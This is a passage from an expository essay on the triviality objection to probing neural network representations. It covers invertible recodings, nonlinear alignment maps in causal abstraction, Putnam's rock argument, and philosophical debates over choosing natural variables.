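where T⁻¹ is the rule that undoes T. A linear probe for the cube of y is the same thing as a linear probe for y whose output then goes through a cube root. So a researcher who searches over invertible recodings is fitting a nonlinear probe, with all of its nonlinearity in one place, after the weighted sums.

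(When the fit isn't exact, the two descriptions can lead to different weights, because errors measured in y³ count mistakes at large values far more heavily than errors measured in y.)

Such a probe is weaker than an arbitrary nonlinear probe, and even weaker than a linear probe followed by an arbitrary output function, because T⁻¹ never gives the same y for two different inputs. In exclusive-or, for example, the sum p + q is 0, 1 or 2, and the targets for these sums are 0, 1 and 0. An output function that sends both 0 and 2 to 0 solves the problem, but it is not invertible, so no recoding of the target corresponds to it. The table compares probes on three targets from the examples above. Every probe except the one in the last row computes a single weighted sum.

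| Probe | Recovers y from its cube | Recovers exclusive-or from p and q | Recovers distance from x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, w·h + b | no | no | no |
| Linear with a free invertible output function (a free recoding of y) | yes | no | no |
| Linear with any output function | yes | yes | no |
| Any function of h | yes | yes | yes |

Confusing the second row with the third makes the objection look stronger than it is. With finitely many states, a random weighted sum gives each state its own number, and a lookup table as the output function can then map those numbers to any target. This result is trivial, but it applies to probes with unrestricted output functions, whereas the objection requires an invertible recoding of the target.

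Researchers have long distrusted unrestricted probes because, as Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, if a family of probes can approximate any function, a good score may come from the probe's own power and not from the activation. They require a family to contain the same probes after any invertible linear change of the activation's coordinates, with or without a shift, and to have a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients, which combine by addition. They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree qualify, with linear probes as degree 1. A linear probe with a freely chosen output function meets the first requirement but not the second, because the choice of function has no fixed number of coefficients.

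Degree-2 probes, the next family in Lee and Kondor's hierarchy, have different strengths from a free recoding. They compute exclusive-or exactly, as p + q − 2pq, and the squared distance as x² + y². On the five values stored as cubes they do no better than a linear probe, because a squared term doesn't help approximate a cube root that is symmetric about zero. They also need many more coefficients to read one number from an activation with 512 entries, 131,841 for a full degree-2 probe compared with 513 for a linear probe.

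### Too few examples, or a very wide layer

A linear probe can also succeed trivially without any recoding. Suppose a researcher has n activations with d entries each. Fitting a linear probe to one number per example means solving n equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant. If n is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position (no equation is a linear combination of the others), an exact solution always exists. With 512 entries, a linear probe can therefore fit any 513 such examples perfectly, even if the targets are random.

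Recoding raises this limit only slightly. If the target takes K ≥ 2 different values and the researcher may replace them with any K numbers, the limit rises from d + 1 examples to d + K − 1. The new numbers add only K − 2 degrees of freedom because shifting or rescaling them all doesn't affect whether a linear fit exists. With d = 512, the limit rises from 513 examples to 516 for a rating from one to five and doesn't change for a two-valued target.

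The exception is a target that has a different value in every example, as a precise measurement usually does. Then K equals n and the limit disappears. Any direction that separates the activations gives a perfect fit to some lookup recoding, however many examples there are. But the lookup table has no entry for a new value, so it can't produce a prediction to score on a new example. A recoding can be tested on new values only if it is a rule that covers them.

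The dice-rolling probe also fails on new examples. Modell therefore warns that the search for recodings needs many more examples than the activation has entries, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest current models.

Testing a probe on held-out examples doesn't rule out a trivial result if the world has very few states, because the test inputs then repeat states used in fitting. Two bits p and q, for example, have four possible states. If a layer maps these to four points that don't all lie in one plane, a linear probe can recover every function of the two bits, including exclusive-or. A layer with entries p, q and max(0, p + q − 1) does this, as do most wide, untrained layers with random weights.

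A version of this holds for quantities that vary continuously. Kutluozen and colleagues restate a classical result on random features, which are the outputs of a nonlinear layer with random weights. If the target is smooth in a suitable sense and the layer is wide enough, a linear probe's average error can be made arbitrarily small with probability close to 1. The probe predicts the original target accurately on new examples, and it succeeds because the layer is wide, whereas the triviality objection concerns the freedom to choose the target. A researcher can check for this effect by fitting the same probe to an untrained network.

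Width alone doesn't make all information linearly decodable, however. Linear probes still failed to decode the board from the untrained Othello-GPT's 512-entry activations. The bounds of Garg and colleagues also imply that, at some widths, a fixed list of sparse features can be decoded nonlinearly but not linearly. Even when features must be linearly decodable, though, a layer can hold exponentially more of them than it has neurons.

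### What noise does to a recoding

The proof that one direction is enough for any finite set of states relies on exact arithmetic. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens. A weighted sum stored in the common 32-bit format can take at most about 4.3 billion values, so most of these prompts must share a value with another, whatever the weights.

Even with a modest number of states, some must lie close together along a single direction. If a probe's outputs for 100,000 prompts lie in a range 100 units wide, at least two of them are no more than about 0.001 apart, and an error of 0.0005 is enough to make those two indistinguishable. The full activations can be much farther apart because they can spread out in thousands of dimensions. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B for 100,000 prompts, and the closest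 two were 0.620 apart.

The full activation has limits too. If it has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, it can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,856 tokens than that, so some of them must collide by having the same activation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which treats the entries as real numbers with unlimited precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) looked for collisions in models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families after rounding the activations, and found none at full precision or 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. As prompts got longer, the activations that were hardest to tell apart also moved closer together, relative to the number of tokens in which the prompts differed.

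Noise also breaks the link between a high R² and a recovered target. Let y be a whole number from 0 to 1,023, which takes ten bits, and suppose the activation contains only one of them, namely whether y is odd. A linear probe for y gets an R² of almost exactly 0. Now recode the target as

T(y) = (1 if y is odd, otherwise 0) + 0.0001 × y

This recoding is invertible because the first term gives the last bit and the tiny second term gives the rest. Nearly all of the recoding's variance comes from the first term, so a linear probe for T(y) reaches an R² of 0.997 while recovering only one of the ten bits. In general, if any part of a target is linear in the activation, the whole target can be recoded invertibly so that a linear probe's R² is as close to 1 as desired.

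Requiring T to be increasing, so that larger values of y get larger codes, doesn't prevent this. If the activation contains only whether y is at least 512, a linear probe for y has an R² of 0.75. Adding 0.0001 × y to that bit gives an increasing recoding that a linear probe predicts with an R² of 0.999. Domanovitz and Erez concluded for similar reasons that an increasing recoding is not enough. They also require the gap between two recoded values to be between κ and 1/κ times the original gap, for some constant κ between 0 and 1. An error of size e in the recoded target then becomes an error of at most e/κ in y. In both ten-bit examples, most neighbouring values of y have codes that are only 0.0001 or 0.0002 apart or in the wrong order, so any κ above 0.0001 excludes the recoding.

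## What happens if the activations may be recoded instead?

If a researcher recodes the activation instead of the target, the triviality objection applies almost without restriction. Suppose an activation holds two bits, p and q, and the target is their exclusive-or, p ⊕ q. No recoding of this target is linear in (p, q). But if we replace each activation (p, q) with (p ⊕ q, q), a linear probe can read the target off the first entry. The replacement is invertible because the exclusive-or of the two new entries is p.

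If the activations may be recoded, any decodable target can be made linearly readable. Suppose there are finitely many activations with at least two entries each, and some function g recovers the target, so that y = g(h). We can number the activations and replace each h with (g(h), the number of h), with zeros in any other entries. Different activations have different numbers, so the recoding is invertible, and its first entry is the target. Nuisance variables limit how far a recoding of the target can go, but they don't limit this recoding because the second entry preserves the information about them.

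Recoding the activations is mathematically the inverse of a joint recoding. A joint recoding uses a function T with T(s) = h, where s is the full state of the input, while recoding the activations uses a function φ with φ(h) = s. The two lead to different claims because a joint recoding changes what the probe predicts, whereas recoding the activations keeps the original target but has the probe predict it from φ(h), which the network never computes.

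A linear probe on φ(h) is a nonlinear probe on h, so its success is no surprise. Another test is to intervene by changing the activation while the network runs and checking the effect on the output. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any invertible function, interventions also fail to reveal when φ, rather than the network, computes the feature.

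### Swapping parts of activations

Their theorem is about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The algorithm describes the network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network's activation.

In one of their test tasks, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Given (A, A) and (B, C), it answers "false". If we replace its value for "the first pair matches" with the value from a run on another input, where the first pair is (D, E), neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm answers "true".

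A researcher does the same to the network by running it on both inputs, copying the part of the activation that supposedly stores "the first pair matches" from one run into the other, and letting the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to the activations. They swap entries of φ(h) and then undo the map:

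h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h of the base input), with some entries taken from φ(h of the other input))

Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others introduced distributed alignment search, in which φ is a rotation. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible. Using a rotation amounts to assuming that the network stores the variables linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that.

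### A theorem about every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task describes any network under some alignment map, given five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, which the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues makes plausible for transformers.
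- From every layer, the network can reach every answer. For each answer, some activation makes the network choose it without a tie.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that fits the order of the computation, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose new values come from runs on real inputs, possibly with earlier swaps applied. Researchers use this kind of swap in practice.

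A toy case shows the main idea of the proof. The task is to compute p ⊕ q, and the proposed algorithm stores p in a variable v and then outputs v ⊕ q. The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are numbered 1 to 4. In the layer of interest, the network's activation has two entries. The first is 1 if p ⊕ q is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the second is the number of the input. Later layers ignore the second entry and output 1 if the first is positive and 0 otherwise. So the network has already computed p ⊕ q by this layer, and p has no further effect on the output.

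An alignment map can still make the layer look as if it stores v:

1. Let φ send the activation for input number k to (k, k), so that either entry alone identifies the input.
2. Swapping the first entry from input j into input k then gives (j, k). There are sixteen such pairs, and the twelve with j ≠ k never occur in a normal run.
3. For each of the twelve, work out the algorithm's answer, which is the p of input j ⊕ the q of input k. Pick an unused activation whose first entry is positive if the answer is 1 and negative if it is 0, and let φ⁻¹ send (j, k) there.

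Every swap now has the predicted effect, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The map contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the rest of the network only converts each entry into an output.

The full proof repeats this layer by layer. Because there are only countably many inputs, there are enough real numbers for each entry of φ(h) to identify the whole activation. Because the network is continuous, uncountably many activations lead to each answer, so there is always an unused one to map to. The spare neurons carry the values of earlier variables forward. Sutter and colleagues call the construction "a form of extreme overfitting".

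A linear alignment map can't do this in the toy case. The algorithm predicts an output of 1 whether we swap v from (1, 1) into (0, 0) or from (0, 0) into (1, 1). Both activations have −1 as their first entry, so both swaps must raise it above 0. But under a linear φ, the two swaps change the activations by exactly opposite amounts, so if one raises the first entry, the other lowers it. Restricting φ to linear maps therefore correctly rules out the claim that this layer stores v in the way the algorithm uses it.

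*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) makes the related point that an exact match, where a network and an algorithm agree under corresponding interventions, doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is.

### What happens when the map has to be learned

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a researcher has to find it by training. Sutter and colleagues tried this on the matching task, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons that was right more than 99% of the time. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear but invertible by design.

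With rotations, the agreement for the algorithm that checks both pairs dropped substantially in the third layer, so a researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the network keeps these variables in its earlier layers. With the nonlinear map, the agreement was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex nonlinear map also reached over 80% agreement in the best of five runs on an untrained network, where guessing would be right about half the time. These scores were measured on inputs held out from training, so the map did more than memorize examples.

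Another algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in one step, stayed near 50% with every map. The theorem suggests that a perfect map exists, though it doesn't strictly apply because the inputs here are continuous. The nonlinear map didn't exceed 55% even on its own 1.28 million training examples, but when Sutter and colleagues gave it only 1,000, it fitted more than 99% of them. They found no two inputs with the same activation, so the activations still contained the necessary information. But inputs with the same matching pairs had third-layer activations as close as 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in which pairs matched. The map was probably too small to separate such close points.

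The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of openly released models, and a task called indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the second name if the names appear in the order ABAB and the first if they appear in the order ABBA. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet Sutter and colleagues found nonlinear maps that aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and the agreement was perfect even for untrained models.

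Untrained models don't solve the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption. The alignment can succeed anyway because the score counts only runs with a swap, and after a swap φ⁻¹ can map the activation to one that produces the right answer. The researchers trained each map on two passes through a million swaps, so they may have trained a new model to do the task inside the old one.

Linear maps followed the models' abilities more closely than nonlinear maps did. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage of training, even before the first step, while linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues say they lean toward the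 linear hypothesis because of this pattern but can't justify the intuition formally.

Trained and untrained models differed more clearly when the test sentences used new names. In the main experiments, the training and test sentences were different but shared names. With separate sets of names, Sutter and colleagues could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained one, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. So testing on new names shows that the alignment with the untrained model was spurious, but it doesn't favour linear maps over nonlinear ones.

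The most direct test used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task was to compute

((x₁ = x₂) and (x₃ = x₄)) or ((x₃ = x₄) and (x₅ = x₆))

One algorithm computes the two "and" clauses and joins them with "or". The other computes whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, and joins these with "and". The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, one to use each algorithm, and then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the results for the layer that the training targeted.

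| Network trained to use | Linear map, its own algorithm | Linear map, the other algorithm | Nonlinear map, the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| two "and" clauses, then "or" | perfect | about 75% | almost no gap |
| one match and one "or" clause, then "and" | perfect | about 65% | perfect |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm, while nonlinear maps barely distinguished it from the other one. The test favored linear maps, however, because training had placed each variable in its own set of neurons. A linear map might have failed on a network that stored its variables nonlinearly.

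Linear maps can also make a network appear to contain variables that it doesn't. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports linear alignment maps that link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a proposed variable. The risk grows as the maps become more flexible. In one case, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear transformation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations alone failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexibility.

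Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow every map, they can make any algorithm fit. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise trading off the map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who studied probes never agreed on how to make that trade-off.

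### Does a rock compute?

Decades earlier, philosophers made a version of this argument about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. On the simplest account, described in *Computation in Context* (2024), an object carries out a computation if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that, whenever the computation goes from one state to the next, the object goes between corresponding physical states.

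Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this condition is almost trivial to satisfy. Suppose a simple machine passes through the states A, B, A, B, while a slowly warming rock passes through the physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ over four minutes. If "A" means "r₁ or r₃" and "B" means "r₂ or r₄", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. Putnam's theorem, which *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes in full, extends this to every ordinary open physical system and every finite automaton without input or output, for any number of steps. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992. His example, as Shagrir recounts it, was that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

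The rock example clearly resembles a lookup recoding. The table that assigns r₁ and r₃ to A was made after the fact, and it contains all the structure the rock supposedly has.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. On his account, the match must hold for what the system would have done in other circumstances as well as for what it did. Putnam's table for the rock gives no reason to think that the rock would go on to B if something put it into A at another time. The computation's state must also have several components, each realised by its own part of the system, and the causal relations among the parts must mirror those in the computation.

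Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejected the reply's appeal to what a system would have done. Shagrir objected that even on Chalmers's account, a single physical system can carry out several computations at once.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues also bears on Chalmers's requirements. Its interventions test what the network would do if a variable had a different value, and each variable of the algorithm has its own entry in φ(h). Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore regard it as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones. However, the entries of φ(h) need not correspond to natural parts of the network, and a defender of Chalmers could require that they do.

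### Cheap implementation, expensive explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and adopt a minimal notion of implementation. Under this notion, a network implements an algorithm if some invertible rewriting of its activations, followed by a grouping of the rewritten variables, turns the network's causal structure into the algorithm's. With no limit on the rewriting, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm for its task. Geiger and colleagues think that even this minimal kind of implementation has some value, because the rewriting provides a way to control the network as the algorithm prescribes.

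They illustrate the cost with two small circuits for the matching task. One circuit computes whether the first pair matches (B₁), whether the second does (B₂), and whether B₁ equals B₂. The other computes whether the first pair matches (D₁) and gets the final answer (D₂) directly from all four inputs. The rewriting

B₁ = D₁, B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise

is invertible and turns one circuit into the other. Apart from swapping 0 and 1, this is the joint recoding that relates disc colours to "mine" and "theirs" in Othello. But to set B₁ to 0 in the direct circuit, one has to set D₁ to 0 and also rewire D₂ so that it reports whether the second pair differs. The intervention puts in part of the algorithm by hand.

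Many people would deny that the direct circuit really follows the pair-by-pair algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to our expectation that a good explanation will usually predict what a system does on new inputs, after further training, or on a loosely defined task. They imagine a child who solves the matching task with shapes and faces. The hypothesis that the child compares the pairs one by one is useful because it predicts that a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow will also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

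If a recoding has little to do with how the network works, there is no reason to expect it to succeed on new inputs. There is some evidence that linear maps do generalise. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues don't conclude that maps must be linear, and they expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

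How well a generalisation test answers the triviality objection depends on how new the inputs are. The nonlinear map for the untrained matching network worked on fresh examples of the same kind, so success on held-out data isn't enough to answer the objection. The language-model test with new names was harder, and the untrained model failed it. Neither test shows that a map must be linear to generalise, so these tests can expose a spurious alignment but don't settle whether the encoding is linear.

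### Which rewritings count as no change?

In a September 2026 paper, Yao, Li and Liu propose that every claim about a representation should include a group of transformations. The group is a set of invertible rewritings of the activation that count only as changes of description. Under their proposal, researchers would also specify the mathematical object the claim is about, how they compute it, and what property it has. That property must stay the same under every transformation in the group.

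Yao and colleagues compare three groups, each containing the next:

| Permitted rewritings | Examples of what they preserve |
|---|---|
| any invertible matrix, plus a shift | success of an unpenalised linear probe; the dimension of a subspace |
| rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, plus a shift | angles between directions; cosine similarity |
| rotations and reflections, plus a shift | distances; the length of a steering vector |

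A linear readout belongs in the first row. If h′ = Ah + t with an invertible matrix A, then

Wh + b = WA⁻¹h′ + (b − WA⁻¹t)

so a linear probe on the rewritten activation gives exactly the same predictions. How the researcher fits the probe can shrink the group, however. The common practice of penalising large weights favours some coordinates over others, and only the rewritings in the last row leave the fitted probe's predictions unchanged.

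The researcher can't always choose a small group, because the network's design sets a minimum. A transformer's attention layers compare tokens by multiplying "query" vectors with "key" vectors. If we multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse, the products don't change, so the network's output doesn't either. The angles between keys can change, however. Yao and colleagues conclude that these angles are properties of a particular set of weights, not of the function the network computes. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, could therefore discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function.

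One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a real fact about them. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that anyone who wants to claim more than that must show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

They sum up their standard as "the strength of a claim is the largest group under which it survives". This works well for comparing a claim about angles with one about linear readouts, but not as a general measure of how informative a claim is. "Some function recovers the prompt from this activation" survives every invertible rewriting, so by this standard it should be among the strongest claims, yet it is true of nearly every transformer. A claim of alignment under an unrestricted φ has the same defect. φ can absorb any invertible rewriting of the activation, so the claim always survives, and under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues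 it is always true. An informative claim needs to survive rewriting and also be false of some networks.

The group of allowed rewritings can be too large even when it includes only linear ones. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Simon Kornblith and others about similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear rewritings. Such a measure can't distinguish two networks if each activation has at least as many entries as there are sampled inputs and neither network's set of activations has linearly dependent rows.

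Naming the group also leaves the researcher free to choose the target, because the transformations act on activations and not on labels. In Othello-GPT, linear probes fail on the labels "black" and "white" but succeed on "mine" and "yours". Both results hold after any invertible linear transformation of the activations, so both are properly stated claims under the proposal, which gives no reason to prefer one set of labels to the other.

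## Does it help to allow only natural variables?

The triviality objection gets much of its force from contrived targets, such as a table that gives every city an arbitrary number. An obvious response is to allow only natural variables, roughly those that people or sciences already use. A researcher could then claim that a network encodes a city's latitude linearly, but a claim about the table wouldn't count. Most researchers already probe for natural variables, such as length, date, colour and language.

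Allowing only natural variables rules out lookup tables. It helps less when two competing descriptions both seem natural, and philosophers have found it hard to explain what makes one description more natural than another.

### Grue emeralds and Minnesotan weather

The standard example of an unnatural variable comes from Nelson Goodman's 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. All emeralds examined so far are green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first statement implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2100 are green, and the second implies that they are blue. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a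 date. He added a partner word, "bleen", with green and blue swapped. Someone who grew up with these two words would define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so for that person "green" is the word with a date in its definition.

In the 1970s David Miller used a similar device against attempts to measure how close a false theory is to the truth. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness, the weather is hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. Suppose that it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. A simple way to score a false theory is to count its errors. Miller then introduced two new conditions. The weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy, or neither. It is "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy, or neither.

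| | Hot, rainy, windy | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
| Theory A | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Theory B | no, no, yes | 2 | no, yes, no | 2 |
| Theory C | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

Theory A is the closest to the truth in the first vocabulary and the furthest from it in the second, and the reverse is true of theory C. The theories are the same in both vocabularies, since each description determines the other. We can't object that the new conditions are complicated "if and only if" constructions, because "rainy" is one too if we start from the new vocabulary. The weather is then rainy if and only if "hot" and "Minnesotan" are both true or both false.

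This is the same joint recoding that made Othello-GPT's board look linear. If "hot" means "black is to move", "rainy" means "the disc on D1 is black" and "windy" means "the disc on E2 is black", then "Minnesotan" means that the disc on D1 is black exactly when black is to move, i.e. it is "mine". "Arizonan" means the same for E2. Theory A then corresponds to a description of the board that gets both colours right but the turn wrong, so it gets the owner of both discs wrong.

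There are many more vocabularies of this kind. Three yes/no conditions distinguish eight states, and there are 8! = 40,320 ways to match the eight patterns of answers to those states. Reordering the conditions or swapping yes and no gives 48 trivial variants of each vocabulary, which leaves 840 that really differ. Anyone who allows only natural variables has to choose among these 840, and logic alone can't settle the choice because of the symmetry between Miller's two vocabularies.

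### Are some properties objectively more natural?

David Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that the world determines which properties are natural. He held that a small minority are perfectly natural, and that things that share them really resemble one another. Finding these properties is the job of physics, and mass and charge are likely examples. Other properties are more natural the more directly they can be defined from the perfectly natural ones. On this view, green is more natural than grue because its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties is shorter.

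Even if Lewis is right, this is hard to apply. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) objects that nobody has the final physics to consult, that judgments about naturalness rest on metaphysicians' intuitions, and that evaluating the variables of biology this way seems to require reducing them to physics. Particle physics also gives researchers little help in deciding whether "this sentence is sarcastic" is an admissible target.

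For Othello, Lewis's standard may even favor the wrong variable. "Black" describes only the surface of a disc, while "mine" also depends on whose turn it is, so "black" has the shorter physical definition. Yet "mine" is the one that linear probes can read. One could reply that Othello-GPT received only a list of moves, not physical discs. But then the most natural variables depend on what the network receives and does, and the standard was supposed to be independent of that.

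The choice of vocabulary also affects what we can conclude from evidence. Suppose we learn only that the weather is rainy. Theories A and B differ only about rain in the first vocabulary, so A must have one error fewer than B, whatever the rest of the weather is like. This doesn't follow in the second vocabulary, where B is closer to the truth if the weather is hot, rainy and windy. We therefore can't compare the theories until we know which vocabulary to use. The encyclopedia suggests that evidence could also bear on the choice of vocabulary, for instance if only some of the candidate properties enter into genuine causal relations.

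Pavel Tichý instead replied to Miller that the two vocabularies don't express the same propositions. Each vocabulary comes with a geometry, in which two states are neighbours if they differ in one condition. Theory A is a neighbour of the truth in the first geometry and at the opposite corner of the cube in the second, so, according to Tichý, the two descriptions of it don't mean the same thing. This fits linear probes rather well, because what a linear probe can recover depends on how the states are arranged as well as on which states the activation distinguishes. It also means that anyone who says "the network encodes the board linearly" has to specify a geometry for the board. But Tichý's reply gives no reason to prefer one geometry, and according to the encyclopedia, without such a reason we may end up with conceptual frameworks that nobody can compare.

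### Can causes pick out the variables?

Perhaps the right variables are those that take part in causes and effects. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, tested this with a very simple system of two particles on a line. Their positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent of each other and each stays the same until something moves it. Spirtes redescribed the system with two other variables:

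C = 2P₁ + P₂

D = P₁ + 2P₂

The recoding is invertible, since P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. Suppose that P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 3, so C is 7 and D is 8. If we move only the first particle, to 0, both new variables change, C to 3 and D to 6. If we instead change only C, from 7 to 4, both positions change, P₁ to 0 and P₂ to 4. Whether an intervention looks local therefore depends on which pair of variables we use to describe it.

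*Green and grue causal variables*, by Eberhardt (2016), extends this result to linear structural equation models, which are common in the social sciences. In these models each variable is a weighted sum of other variables plus a noise term:

x = Bx + e

Here x is the list of variables, B the matrix of weights and e the noise. If we switch to y = Ux, for any invertible matrix U, the equation becomes

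y = (UBU⁻¹)y + Ue

which has the same form, so the form of the equations can't tell us whether to use x or y. Eberhardt calls this indistinguishability "quite general" and considers two possible tie-breakers, the possibility of intervening and a preference for simpler causal systems.

Intervention may help identify the natural variables in the particle example. Changing C while holding D fixed means moving two particles at once by coordinated amounts. Spirtes points out that no reliable mechanism could do that if the particles are far apart, because the signal would have to travel faster than light. This argument doesn't apply to variables that share a location, such as a person's IQ and personality. It doesn't apply to networks either. A researcher can add any vector to an activation, so changing C alone is exactly as easy as changing P₁ alone.

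A deeper difficulty is that an intervention can test a choice of variables only if we know which actions count as interventions on which variables. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A too, and keeps asking for another attempt until the result matches the prediction. By this standard, no experiment could prove Sofia wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions is circular in this way if it has four desirable properties. They also describe five rules that avoid this circularity, so experiments can refute causal models, but only relative to assumptions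 about which interventions the experimenter performed.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) proposes choosing elementary actions on the system before choosing variables, then treating each action as an intervention on one variable. For some technical devices, the hardware shows which actions are elementary. The separate entries of a neural network's activation are somewhat like hardware, but researchers rarely expect a target such as colour to occupy exactly one entry.

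Spirtes's paper gives an example even closer to the Othello case. Let A and B be two independent yes/no variables, and let C be their exclusive-or. We can change C by changing either A or B, and nothing about C itself favours one over the other. In Othello, we can turn "theirs" into "mine" by flipping the disc or by handing the turn to the other player. Flipping the disc changes the label of one square, while handing over the turn changes the labels of all the discs on the board, so the legal moves may differ. The instruction "make this disc mine" is therefore ambiguous until we also say what stays fixed.

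The other tie-breaker, simplicity, sometimes works. In another of Spirtes's examples, one variable causes another, and the noise terms are independent. After the same recoding as for the particles, each new variable depends on the other, and the noise terms are correlated. Most people would prefer the simpler original. In the particle example, the correlation of 0.8 between C and D also counts against them, because neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

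But two sets of variables can be equally simple. Suppose the two positions follow normal distributions with the same variance, as in Spirtes's example. Their sum and difference are then independent too, and each stays the same until something changes it, so their causal graph is just as simple as the one for P₁ and P₂. The sum and difference aren't particularly contrived either. For particles of equal mass, half the sum is the centre of mass and the difference is the separation, and physicists often use both.

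### Good variables for a purpose

Perhaps we don't need a single correct set of variables. According to *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables", but some choices can still lead to inaccurate or misleading models. James Woodward has proposed criteria for choosing variables for causal explanation, and Rice lists seven of them. It should be clear what would happen if someone changed a variable, and its effects should be unambiguous. It should be possible to change each variable independently of the others. Relationships among the variables should be as close to deterministic as possible, remain stable when background conditions change, satisfy the usual statistical conditions for causal graphs, and together form an accurate graph.

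Total cholesterol fails on the first two counts. It combines LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. Dong explains in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that two patients can have the same total and very different risks, so a trial that lowers the total doesn't measure a definite effect on heart disease. Dong adds that total cholesterol may be fine for studying some other outcome, and that whether to use it depends on the study.

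Woodward's criteria give mixed results for Othello. Stability favours labelling discs "mine" and "theirs" rather than "black" and "white", because the rule for legal moves then stays the same whoever is about to move, while the rule for black and white reverses with every turn. But it is ambiguous what making a disc "mine" means, which counts against that labelling, at least until the description includes whose turn it is. The criteria are more useful than a bare appeal to naturalness because they give reasons that someone can check, but they don't produce a ranking when those reasons conflict.

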